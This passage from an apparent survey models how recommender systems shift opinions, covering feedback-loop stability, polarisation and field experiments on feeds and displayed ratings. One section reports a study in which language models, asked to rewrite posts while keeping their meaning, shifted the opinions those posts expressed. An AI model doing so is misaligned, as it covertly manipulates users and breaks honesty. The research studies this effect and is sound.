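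With a = 0.2, c = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this gives cut-offs at ±0.45. A reader with an innate opinion above 0.45 gets a +1 majority. Between the cut-offs, either majority can last, and a reader with an innate opinion of 0.3 ends near 0.5 or near −0.1, depending largely on the early clicks. The simulations matched these cut-offs closely.

The +1 limit is a weighted average of x* and 1 − 2ε, so with ε = 0.05 every reader whose innate opinion is below 0.9 ends up with a higher one. An even, random mix of articles would instead pull opinions toward 0. The table applies the formulas to a reader with an innate opinion of 0.33 and a +1 majority.

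| Share of articles chosen at random | Long-run opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.22 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.39 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.52 | 73% |

More randomness reduces the effect on the reader's opinion, but it also reduces clicks. The extreme case is a reader with an innate opinion of 0. If their opinion never moved, they would click on half of the articles whatever the aggregator showed, so all the extra clicks from personalisation come from the change in their opinion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this steering, although the aggregator only counts clicks and isn't designed to change opinions.

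### When the loop multiplies an opinion

Now suppose that the platform has items at every position and always shows one at k times the reader's current opinion. With a = 0.1, b = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = 0.1 x* + (0.6 + 0.3k) x(t)

The number in brackets is the loop's *gain*, the amount tomorrow's opinion changes per unit change in today's. For one person it is also the spectral radius, so the loop settles whenever the gain is below 1. The table gives the limits for someone with an innate opinion of 0.2.

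| Item shown | Gain | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|
| matches the opinion (k = 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| overstates it by 20% (k = 1.2) | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| overstates it by 50% (k = 1.5) | 1.05 | 0.8 |
| always +1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Items that match the person's opinion, as a perfect prediction would produce, leave it at x*. Items that overstate the opinion by 20 per cent move it to 2.5 x*, for x* up to one third, where the items reach the end of the scale. At 50 per cent the gain is above 1, so the opinion keeps growing until the items reach 1. With x* = 0.2, the opinion rises from 0.2 to 0.68 in the 12 rounds this takes. The items then stay at 1, and the opinion settles at 0.25 x* + 0.75, which is 0.8.

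A platform with only extreme items takes a person with a positive opinion to the same place. The gain is only 0.6 because the item no longer depends on how strong the opinion is, so the opinion converges quickly. Even someone with an innate opinion of 0.01 ends at 0.75. A gain below 1 therefore ensures that the loop settles, but not that it settles near the innate opinion.

In general, the gain is below 1 when k < 1 + a/c. This limit on overstatement is higher when people give more weight to their innate opinion relative to the items. Here a/c is one third, so the limit is an overstatement of 33 per cent. Above that limit, the final opinion also depends on the path. At k = 1.5, the person with an innate opinion of 0.2 has a second resting point at −0.7, and their opinion settles there if anything ever pushes it below −0.4.

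Whether a platform that follows clicks shows people items more extreme than their own opinions depends on why they click. If the click rule of Rossi and colleagues is extended to items between −1 and 1, a person at 0.2 clicks on an item at 0.2 with probability 0.52 and on an item at 1 with probability 0.6. The most extreme item on the person's side is always the most likely to be clicked. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, instead assume that the reward falls as the distance between item and opinion grows. The best item is then the one that matches the opinion, and a platform that found it every time would leave people's opinions unchanged. Much of the disagreement between these models about polarisation comes from their different assumptions about why people click and which items are available.

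### Many users and one popular video

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, combine both kinds of reward in simulations of 500 people on a video platform. People tend to like videos near their own opinion, but they watch longer when a video is on their side and both it and they are extreme. The share w of a video that a person watches is 1/(1 + e^(−5xu)), which is half of any neutral video and over 99 per cent when x and u are both 1. In most runs the opinion then follows

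x(t+1) = 0.9 [w u + (1 − w) x(t)] + 0.1 x*

The platform scores each video for each person, partly from that person's own likes and watch times and partly from the video's share of everyone's recent likes. It then picks a video at random, with better odds for higher scores. The model has no friendships between people, so they affect one another only through what is popular.

Davidson and Ye do not derive a stability condition. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds, by which point the opinions had largely stopped changing. The fixed points of the rule explain much of what they found. Someone who sees only neutral videos ends at 0.18 x*, and a neutral person who sees only videos at 1 ends at about 0.9.

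| Positions available | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 (only −1 and 1) | opinions moved to the two ends, and people liked and watched over 90% |
| 3 to 9 | one video went viral and opinions gathered around it, most strongly when a neutral video existed |
| 11 or more | people received videos near their own opinion, and opinions changed little |

With 21 positions, an initially moderate population became more extreme when the platform stuck more strictly to the highest-scoring videos. At strict settings, the population's mean squared opinion rose by 69 per cent and its average distance from the mean by 34 per cent. The same platform brought an initially polarised population slightly closer together. In another set of runs, polarisation rose when popularity made up less than half of the score and fell when it made up more.

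Popularity reduced polarisation because the viral video was nearly always neutral or close to it. This follows partly from the assumption that popularity counts everyone's likes together, so two camps can't each have their own viral video unless only the two extreme positions exist. Davidson and Ye acknowledge this and suggest tracking popularity within groups of similar users. The results show the effect of a single shared hit and are less informative about a platform with separate audiences.

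### A platform that is paid for engagement and fined for extremes

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add friendships and several related topics. In their continuous-time model, each opinion moves toward friends' opinions, the person's innate opinion and the recommended position, and a person's opinions on related topics influence one another. The platform chooses its recommendations to minimise a running cost. The cost falls with engagement, measured as opinion times recommended position. It rises when opinions are extreme or far from where they would settle without the platform, when recommendations are strong, and when friends are shown different things.

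The case of one person, one topic and an innate opinion of 0 shows how the stability condition arises. Let e be the weight on engagement, r the weight on strong recommendations, and q the combined weight on extreme and displaced opinions. The cost per unit of time is

q x² − e x u + r u² = r (u − e x/2r)² + (q − e²/4r) x²

The platform can bring the first term on the right to zero by recommending u = e x/2r. The rest is positive for every non-zero opinion exactly when q > e²/4r. The general condition has the same form but uses the smallest value of each penalty weight and the largest engagement weight across people and topics. When it holds, there is one best policy, and it brings opinions to a stable equilibrium.

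If the condition fails, an extreme opinion can lower the cost, and the outcome depends on how easily the platform can sustain one. Suppose q and r are 1 and the person's innate opinion and the recommendation pull equally hard. If the platform recommends k times the person's current opinion x, that opinion changes at rate (k − 2)x. It grows when k is above 2, the earlier limit of 1 + a/c when a equals c.

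| Engagement weight e | Outcome |
|---|---|
| below 2 | the condition holds, and the best policy returns the opinion to 0 |
| 2 to just under 2.5 | the condition fails, but the best policy still returns the opinion to 0 |
| exactly 2.5 | no best policy exists |
| above 2.5 | the cost falls without limit if the platform pushes the opinion ever further out |

At 2.5, the total cost keeps falling as k approaches 2 because the opinion stays away from 0 for longer. But at k = 2 the opinion never moves and the total cost jumps up to zero, so the platform can get as close as it likes to the lowest cost but can't reach it. Mariano and Frasca construct a two-topic example of the same failure.

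In another of their examples, the best policy lets an opinion grow forever. In a one-person version with q = 6.25, e = 5 and r = 1, the cost is (u − 2.5x)², so recommending 2.5 times the opinion has zero cost, however extreme the opinion becomes. Any policy that brought the opinion back would have a higher cost. The heavy penalty on extreme opinions does not prevent this growth, because the engagement reward cancels it exactly. In a third example, the platform controls one topic and lets the opinion on the other grow.

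Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add a penalty m(u − x)² for recommendations far from the person's current opinion. The one-person condition becomes q + m > (e + 2m)²/(4(r + m)). When q and r are both 1, this still requires e below 2, whatever m is. The penalty does help against runaway opinions. In the table's example, the engagement weight above which the recommender gains by pushing the opinion outward forever rises from 2.5 to 2.5 + m/2.

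The same paper brings back non-zero innate opinions, which add a constant pull, and reports two more failures. In the first, a simulation of ten mutual friends, the policy corrects for the pull, but the group's average opinion on one topic grows exponentially while the differences between members settle. In the second, no constant correction can balance the pull, and the standard method for constructing the policy fails.

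Mariano and Frasca read the condition as a limit on how much a platform may reward engagement. The limit is conservative, as the second row of the table shows. Opinions in their model have no upper bound, so on a real scale "grows forever" would mean that opinions reach the end of the scale. The platform in these models knows every opinion and every friendship, and can recommend any position.

### Users who click less as their opinions drift

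In the models above, people never try to protect their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, assume that items have an effect only when clicked and that users can choose to skip some. After a click, the opinion follows the rule of Rossi and colleagues. After a skip, it becomes a weighted average of x* and the current opinion, with weights in the ratio a to b, so it moves back toward x*.

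The platform shows the same item u every time, and time is divided into blocks. A user who always clicks ends at (a x* + c u)/(a + c), as before. A user who clicks less in each successive block eventually stops clicking and returns to x*. A third user cuts back only if their opinion at the end of a block is further from x* than a chosen tolerance. This user's opinion stays within the tolerance, but only at the ends of blocks.

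The difference can be large. In one simulation, x* is −1, the item is at 1, the weights are a = 0.25, b = 0.2 and c = 0.55, a block has eight items, and the tolerance is 0.1. A user who always clicks ends at 0.375, mildly in favour of something they had completely opposed. The user with the tolerance goes from eight clicks per block to five and then to two. In a two-click block, their opinion reaches about 0.32 after the second click and is back near −1 by the end.

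Users in this model want to enjoy the content and also keep their opinion. When both matter equally and each click is worth 1, always clicking leaves the user worse off than never clicking. The user with a tolerance does best in the simulations because they get some enjoyment and end each block close to x*.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) places a user in a network of friends who always click. The user clicks with some probability and divides it by a fixed factor whenever their opinion drifts beyond their tolerance. If constant clicking would take the user beyond the tolerance, and the user has no influence on the others, this probability falls to zero with certainty. As long as it stays above any given positive level, a run of clicks long enough to push the opinion past the tolerance will eventually occur and cause another cut. The result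 depends on the assumption that the probability never recovers, but real users might start clicking again once their opinion had returned.

A user who stops clicking still drifts because of their friends, like the bystander in Wu and colleagues' steering example. Suppose everyone has an innate opinion of 0, the platform shows items at 1, the weights are as in the previous simulation, and nobody listens to themselves. The friends end at 0.69 and the user who quits ends at 0.31, so quitting avoids only a little over half of the shift. Quitting is worthwhile only if a unit of drift matters to the user roughly 2.6 times as much as a unit of clicking, whereas 1.5 times would be enough without friends.

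### Individuals can move while the population looks the same

Lanzetti and colleagues ask whether opinion surveys would show such changes. Everyone in their model follows the rule of Rossi and colleagues, with the same weights, but opinions and items can take any value. In the simplest case, the platform gives each person one random item at the start and keeps showing it. Each person's opinion then converges to η x* + (1 − η)u, where η = a/(a + c).

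If innate opinions and items follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then final opinions also follow a bell curve with mean 0, and their standard deviation is σ√(η² + (1 − η)²). The typical (root-mean-square) change in a person's opinion is (1 − η)√2 σ.

| Weights | Final spread of opinions | Typical individual change |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, c = 0.3 | 0.79σ | 1.06σ |
| a close to 0 | σ | 1.41σ |

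In the second row, people give almost no weight to their innate opinions, and each ends up at the position of their item. The distribution of opinions across the population does not change, because the items were spread like the opinions they replaced, but people have switched sides in both directions. A survey that followed the same people would find large changes that an exit poll of different people each time would not detect.

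The effect depends on how well the items match people's innate opinions. When Lanzetti and colleagues simulated 5,000 people with innate opinions spread evenly from 0 to 2 and items centred on 0, the whole distribution shifted toward the items, though some individuals moved the other way. The platform tried a new random item every fifth step and otherwise showed the one that had earned the highest reward so far. This exploration quickly makes the model too complicated to solve exactly, because each new item may or may not replace the old one. Their simulations suggest that the difference between individual and population change persists if the platform explores rarely enough.

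## Recommenders that change whom people listen to

A feed that ranks posts by what a user is likely to enjoy also changes whose opinions reach that user. Most of the models so far keep the influence matrix W fixed while opinions change. When a platform shifts weight between friends according to their opinions, W depends on opinions that W itself helped to produce.

Selective listening alone doesn't polarise people who only average opinions. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, prove this for a measure they call the network disagreement index. The index is the sum, over all pairs of friends, of the squared difference between their opinions multiplied by the weight of their link. If each link has the same weight in both directions, a round of DeGroot averaging never raises the index, even if people listen almost entirely to others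 like themselves. In the chain of A, B and C, the index falls from 0.68 to 0.18 in the first round and stays there while the opinions swap.

The result depends on the measure, because the index includes only differences between friends. In the earlier line of five people with fully stubborn ends, the limit for β near 1 had a larger variance than the innate opinions but a smaller index, 0.25 compared with 0.5.

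### People who favour agreeable evidence

Dandekar and colleagues get divergence from *biased assimilation*, which Charles Lord and colleagues demonstrated in experiments in 1979. People accept evidence that confirms their view and scrutinise evidence against it, so the same mixed evidence can drive two sides further apart. Let w be the weight a person gives to their own opinion x, d the total weight of their links, and s the sum of their friends' opinions, each multiplied by its link weight. The next opinion is

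[w x + xᵇ s] / [w + xᵇ s + (1 − x)ᵇ (d − s)]

The exponent b is the bias. Setting b = 0 gives the DeGroot rule. With b = 1, someone whose opinion is 0.8 counts support for position 1 four times as heavily as support for position 0.

The threshold for b is easiest to see for one person with w = 0 whose sources have a constant average opinion m. Measure opinions by their log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). Then

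log-odds(t+1) = b × log-odds(t) + ln(m/(1 − m))

This is the familiar rule with a constant term, but with b in place of the matrix. If b is below 1, the opinion settles at a single point, which is more extreme than m unless m is 0.5. With m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, it settles at 0.69. If b is above 1, the opinion moves away from the fixed point toward 0 or 1. With m = 0.6 and b = 2, the fixed point is 0.4. Someone who starts at 0.45 moves to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.77, toward 1, while someone who starts at 0.35 moves to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.11, toward 0, although both hear the same sources. Dandekar and colleagues prove that this threshold of b = 1 is the same for any self-weight.

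They then study two groups of the same size, one starting above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. The table shows where groups starting at 0.6 and 0.4 end up if links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups (a homophily, h, of 5) and nobody gives weight to their own last opinion.

| Bias b | Final opinions |
|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 and 0.07 |
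| 1 or more | 1 and 0 |

For other levels of homophily, the boundary between consensus and lasting disagreement is 2/(h + 1), so homophily matters here only together with bias.

### Recommending a red book or a blue one

Dandekar and colleagues also examine three simple recommendation algorithms. In their model, half of all books are red and half are blue, and a person's opinion x is the share of red books they own. An unbiased person is equally likely to accept a recommended book of either colour. A biased person accepts a red book with probability x and a blue one with probability 1 − x. An algorithm polarises if, for someone with mostly red books, the next book they accept is red with probability above x, and likewise for blue.

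The table applies their formulas to someone with x = 0.7, in a large population whose opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Algorithm | What it recommends | Chance that an accepted book is red: unbiased person | Biased person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | a random book from a random owner of one of the person's books | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| SimpleICF | the book that shares most owners with a random one of the person's books | 0.70 | 0.84 |
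| SimplePPR | the book that SimpleSALSA's procedure reaches most often in many repetitions | 1 | 1 |

SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF polarise only biased people, while SimplePPR polarises everyone. Even if red books are only slightly more likely to come up for a person, an algorithm that always picks the most likely book will always recommend a red one. These results cover one recommendation from a fixed record of who owns which books. Dandekar and colleagues left open what happens as purchases change the record.

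### A platform that hides disagreement

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, let a platform change the links between people. Opinions run from −1 to 1 and follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with each person treating their innate opinion as one more friend's opinion. Opinion updates alternate with the platform's changes to the links.

1. People discuss until their opinions settle on the current links.
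2. The platform redistributes weight among the links to minimise disagreement at those opinions, measured by the same index as above. Each person's total weight must stay the same, and the overall change to the weights can't exceed a share ε of their original size. (Size here is the square root of the sum of squared weights.)

Step 1 always has a single limit, since everyone keeps some weight on their innate opinion. Chitra and Musco use standard results on alternating minimisation to show that repeating the two steps in turn also converges. Step 1 moves opinions to where the sum of disagreement and internal conflict (the total squared distance between final and innate opinions) is lowest. Step 2 reduces disagreement without changing internal conflict, so the sum never rises.

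Polarisation, which they define as the sum of squared distances from the mean opinion, can rise all the while. After each discussion,

polarisation + 2 × disagreement + internal conflict = polarisation of the innate opinions

The right-hand side is constant. Since disagreement plus internal conflict never rises, polarisation plus disagreement never falls. If the platform reduces disagreement, polarisation must therefore rise by at least as much. The platform undoes the agreement that discussion produced, but the equation implies that final opinions can't be more polarised than the innate ones.

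Two equal groups with innate opinions −1 and 1 show how large the effect can be. If each person's links to the other group have total weight c, the groups settle at −1/(2c + 1) and 1/(2c + 1), regardless of how many friends people have in their own group.

| Weight on the other group | Final opinions | Variance | Disagreement per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 5 | ±0.09 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
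| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0 | ±1 | 1 | 0 |

Chitra and Musco call the situation in the first row *fragile consensus*, and they prove that random networks with two communities behave this way up to constant factors. If each person has 50 friends in their own group and ten in the other, an ε of 0.45 is enough to cut every link between the groups, which raises the variance 441-fold. The spectral radius of the discussion step stays at 60/61 because it depends only on each person's total weight, which the platform must preserve.

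The table also shows that the platform can increase the disagreement it aims to reduce. Cutting some of the links between groups lets their opinions drift apart, which increases disagreement across the remaining links. Disagreement falls below its original level only when almost all the links between groups are gone.

Chitra and Musco ran the process on a network of 556 Reddit users who posted in the politics forum and a network of 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi assembly elections. At ε = 0.5, polarisation rose by a factor of around 700 on Reddit and 60 on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement also rose for every ε below 0.7, consistent with the two-group example.

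These factors are large partly because the starting polarisation was small. The average Reddit user had 32 links, so in the model their innate opinion made up only about 3 per cent of each new opinion. Discussion therefore left little disagreement at the start. Chitra and Musco estimated the innate opinions by scoring the sentiment of users' posts, assuming that the scores were settled opinions, and working backwards through the model.

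The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the platform's objective, 0.2 times the sum of squared weights, which encourages the platform to spread weight over many links. Polarisation then rose by at most 4 per cent and disagreement by at most 5 per cent, whatever ε was. The penalty probably works by outweighing the original objective. In the first row of the two-group table, a link between the groups adds 0.009 to disagreement and 0.4 to the penalty. A platform that profits from hiding disagreement would have to give up most of that profit, so it's unlikely to adopt the remedy unprompted.

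### When the starting gap decides

With constant weights, ρ(M) below 1 rules out a second fixed point. If the weights depend on opinions, the matrix can change from round to round, so no single spectral radius applies to all initial opinions.

Suppose two groups of equal size have innate opinions 0.2 and 0.8, and everyone has α = 0.8. The platform shows people an equal mix of both groups' posts if the groups' opinions are at most 0.3 apart, and only their own group's posts otherwise.

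| Starting opinions | Gap | After one round | After two rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 0.34 and 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.31 and 0.69 | 0.29 and 0.71 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Both rows have the same people, innate opinions and platform rule. The two groups nearly merge in the first row, but in the second they move apart until each is back at its innate opinion. The spectral radius is 0.8 at both fixed points, so each attracts opinions that start close enough to it, but calculating the spectral radius at one doesn't show that the other exists. If people gave no weight to their innate opinions, the groups would merge completely in the first row and stay 0.32 apart in the second.

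In this example, the final opinions also depend on history. If the platform mixes everyone's posts for a while before introducing the filter, the groups are only 0.12 apart by then and the filter changes nothing. If the filter is there from the start and people begin at their innate opinions, the groups never move. A filter that responded smoothly to the gap could also have two such limits, with a third fixed point between them from which any small deviation would grow.

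Biased assimilation also allows several outcomes. When b = 1, h = 5 and one group starts at 0.7, a second group starting at 0.45 first drifts down slightly and then follows the first group to 1. If the second group starts at 0.35 instead, it goes to 0 while the first group goes to 1.

Models in which people influence each other only when their opinions differ by less than a fixed tolerance have the same kind of threshold. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) adds to such a model a platform that favours contact between people with similar opinions, and more groups with different opinions remain as a result. According to the literature review in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalisation polarises opinions depends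 largely on how opinions are assumed to change.

### Recommending new friends

Platforms also suggest new contacts, often because two users have friends in common. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, found that such suggestions increase polarisation even if the algorithm ignores opinions, because they produce tightly knit communities. They also found that linking people with few friends in common favoured moderate opinions in populations where some people shift their opinions toward those of outsiders they meet and others shift away.

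In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) mix this rule with one that suggests people of similar opinion. In each round, everyone gains one suggested friend and drops a random existing one. Each person then keeps 99 per cent of their own opinion and adds a tenth of the average of tanh(0.3x) over their friends, where x is a friend's opinion. The tanh curve levels off, which limits the influence of extreme friends, and opinions stay between −10 and 10.

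In a well-mixed network, everyone ends near 9.95 or everyone near −9.95. Two equal groups with a homophily of 5 can also stay at 6.4 and −6.4, and such a split is stable whenever homophily is above about 2.8. Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore aren't quite right that any connected network with fixed links reaches consensus, so that the recommender must be the cause of any polarisation. The stability of these splits helps to explain why friend-of-a-friend suggestions polarise opinions, since they build communities separate enough to hold opposite views.

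In the simulations, both kinds of suggestion polarised people once the algorithm favoured similarity strongly enough. Suggestions based mainly on opinion did so with a weaker preference for similarity and split the population into two camps of about the same size, while those based mainly on common friends left one large group and many small opposing ones. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports similar fragmentation in a model where people either adopt a contact's opinion or replace the contact. Choosing replacements among friends of friends raised polarisation and broke the network into many pieces.

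Recommending people by a mix of similar opinions and common friends did better than using either alone. When the algorithm strongly favoured similar opinions, giving a quarter to a half of the weight to common friends, with only a weak preference for people who shared many, kept the network connected and opinions at their most moderate. These results come from simulated networks, and the useful range depends on the other settings.

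Simulations that use language models instead of equations give similar results. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that chose their own contacts formed opposing camps, while on random or fixed networks one camp dominated. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reports that recommendations raised polarisation, but they also gave agents more content per round, and the increase was smaller when the amount of content was equal.

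### Recommending what the neighbourhood thinks

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) changes how the platform picks content and leaves friendships unchanged. Users update their opinions by the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with a share of each new opinion coming from one content creator. Creators adjust their content toward their audience's opinions.

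If every creator's audience stays the same, creators are extra members of the network, and all opinions settle (Theorem 1). In the same theorem, friends and recommended content have opposing influence on the result because their shares must sum to 1. A second result covers a *greedy* recommender, which always shows the closest creator. If users have no friends and creators never change, every user moves toward their creator, and audiences stay fixed because someone who moves straight toward the nearest creator never ends up closer to a different one. The outcome again depends on starting opinions, because users on either side of the midpoint between two creators move in opposite directions.

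The socially aware recommender averages the opinions of everyone who can influence the user within d steps, including the user, and shows content close to that average. With d = 0, it uses only the user's own opinion and is called greedy. In a simulation with 600 users, 50 creators and about 11 connections per user, the greedy version produced clusters around creators. Clustering and satisfaction, measured by how close content is to the user's opinion, both fell as d rose. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering dropped sharply and satisfaction stayed high. Three steps can reach much of a network this size, so users probably saw content near the average opinion of a large part of the network rather than of their own circle. With 21 connections per user instead of 11, clustering was lower even under the greedy recommender.

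Schüepp and colleagues also used a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but they assigned the opinions themselves, giving similar ones to members of the same community. For this network, they compared snapshots of opinions after 20 rounds but reported no clustering or satisfaction scores, so the evidence for d = 3 comes mainly from the artificial network.

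## How far displayed predictions and feeds move real people

The simulations in the earlier sections assume a value for how strongly people respond to what a platform shows them. Wu and colleagues set most platform susceptibilities near 0.9 without estimating any from data. Two kinds of experiment give some idea of the real values. In one, people see a prediction or a score and then record their own judgement. In the other, researchers change real users' feeds for days or weeks and then survey them.

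The first kind is closer to the model, in which raising a displayed prediction by one point raises a person's starting opinion by β points. Researchers can estimate β by randomly altering the displayed predictions and measuring how much opinions change.

### False predictions for films, television and jokes

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues showed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, predictions that were sometimes false. In one experiment, users re-rated films. Their ratings were fairly consistent but tended to move toward the false prediction, and some switched between positive and negative. In another, users rated films for the first time and leaned toward the prediction whether or not it was accurate. Sami's university lecture *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009) reports that about 60 per cent of repeat ratings matched the old one, and that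 more did when the site displayed an accurate prediction.

The users also expressed dissatisfaction with inaccurate predictions, according to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*. Joseph Konstan, who co-led the group, concluded that a system that lies gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. In the model's terms, β would fall for a platform that is often wrong. This matters more for steering, where the platform keeps predicting something a person doesn't believe, than for perfect prediction, whose errors vanish as the loop settles.

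Adomavicius and colleagues measured the size of the effect in three laboratory experiments, all using a scale of one to five stars (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013).

- In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Most saw an invented prediction of how they would rate it, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, before or after watching. Some of them learned that the system was an early test version and its prediction only tentative.
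- In the second, 197 people watched a show they hadn't seen before. An algorithm predicted each person's rating from their earlier ones, and the researchers displayed that prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5 stars or showed none.
- In the third, 61 people rated jokes, 40 of them next to a prediction that the researchers had left alone or shifted by up to 1.5 stars.

In each comparison below, the high and low predictions were three stars apart, so the slope is a third of the difference in ratings.

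| What people saw | Difference in ratings (stars) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Invented prediction before the episode | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Invented prediction after the episode | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Invented prediction from a "test version" | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Altered personal prediction for a show | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Altered personal prediction for a joke | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The joke experiment is the most informative because each person saw many predictions. Ratings rose in a nearly straight line with the size of the alteration, as the model assumes. The correlation between the alteration and a person's rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, so a few people moved away from the prediction. The slopes from the first experiment are less certain because each group had only about 30 people. The 0.23 could plausibly be anything from 0.07 to 0.40, and the 0.08 isn't statistically distinguishable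 from zero.

With a slope of 0.35, the error in a false prediction shrinks quickly if the platform learns from the ratings. If the platform overstates a person's liking by 1.5 stars and then always predicts the person's latest rating, the error falls to 0.53 stars after one re-rating, 0.18 after two and 0.06 after three. These numbers fit Sami's description of such manipulation as "(somewhat) self-sustaining".

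### Why a shifted rating is only a rough measure of β

A displayed prediction may change what people report without changing what they think. In the comedy experiment, predictions shown after the episode worked about as well as those shown before it, which suggests that the predictions changed people's ratings more than their experience of watching. The platform would still learn from the altered rating, as the model describes, but friends who talked about the show might hear the unaltered opinion.

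The experiments also tested weak opinions. Participants had never seen the show, and the researchers altered the displayed predictions only for shows with predicted ratings near the middle of the scale. Someone's view of abortion or of a war probably moves less. But a single number on a screen is a weaker influence than weeks of articles and videos chosen to match a prediction, which is the influence that β represents in Wu and colleagues' model. Wu and colleagues cite Adomavicius and colleagues as evidence of platform influence, but describe their work as a study of television advertisements.

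A single rating doesn't show how long the change lasts. In the model, people return to the same innate opinion every morning. If a shift in rating fades within the hour, the measured slope overstates β. If people keep part of the shift, repeated displays could move them much further than any constant β would.

### One extra vote on a comment

A score based on earlier readers' votes is a crude prediction of what the next reader will think, and it influences the votes that then change it. For *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor spent five months randomly altering the starting ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Raising the starting rating made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and increased its final rating by 25 per cent on average. If 10 readers in 100 would have voted up an unaltered comment,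 about 13 would have voted up one with a raised rating.

These figures show that an arbitrary first signal can persist in a real feedback loop for as long as people keep voting. They don't give a value of β, because they measure how often people vote, and the score isn't a prediction of any particular reader's opinion.

Negative votes, by contrast, had no net effect in the long run, because some readers followed them while others corrected them with positive votes. Wu and colleagues' convergence result assumes that people always move toward what they see, which would exclude those who voted to correct a score. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence whom MIT News interviewed, suggested that the difference between positive and negative votes might reflect a general positive bias on that site. The effect of positive votes appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but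 not for economics, IT, general news or entertainment.

More votes don't necessarily mean changed opinions, since a high score could attract readers who already liked the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers observed the same users many times, so they could compare the share of positive votes within groups of similar users. That share changed, and they found little evidence that the altered scores attracted different types of voter. Taylor concludes that opinion change is at least one significant part of the effect.

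### When an AI rewrites what people say

Platforms now also edit people's messages to one another. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked them to draft or improve posts while preserving the meaning. Classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Even among rewritten posts that stayed on the author's side, the models shifted the expressed opinions in consistent directions. Gemma-3-12B, for instance, made posts more favourable on every topic in one collection except atheism. The study measured changes only in texts, but it cites experiments in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the opinions people expressed.

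To see what such edits could do to a group, they add the edits to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. If the AI moves every post a fixed share of the way toward its own neutral point, it acts like an extra neighbour with a fixed opinion whom everyone hears. Suppose everyone has the same number of friends, the average innate opinion is 0.5, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way toward 1, so a post at 0.5 reads as 0.55. The group's average settles at 0.545 when everyone has α = 0.5, but at 0.74 when everyone has α = 0.9. The shift is larger in the second case because people who listen closely to their friends pass more of it on, and the AI edits their posts again. A bias of 0.05 per post can therefore become a shift of 0.24 in the group's average without any retraining.

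### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether a platform's ranking algorithm changes its users' political opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives these effects in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their old feed.

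| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on a combined index of policy and news opinions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, the difference in how warmly they feel toward the two parties. The University of St.Gallen suggests in its summary of the study that opinions on current issues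 shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

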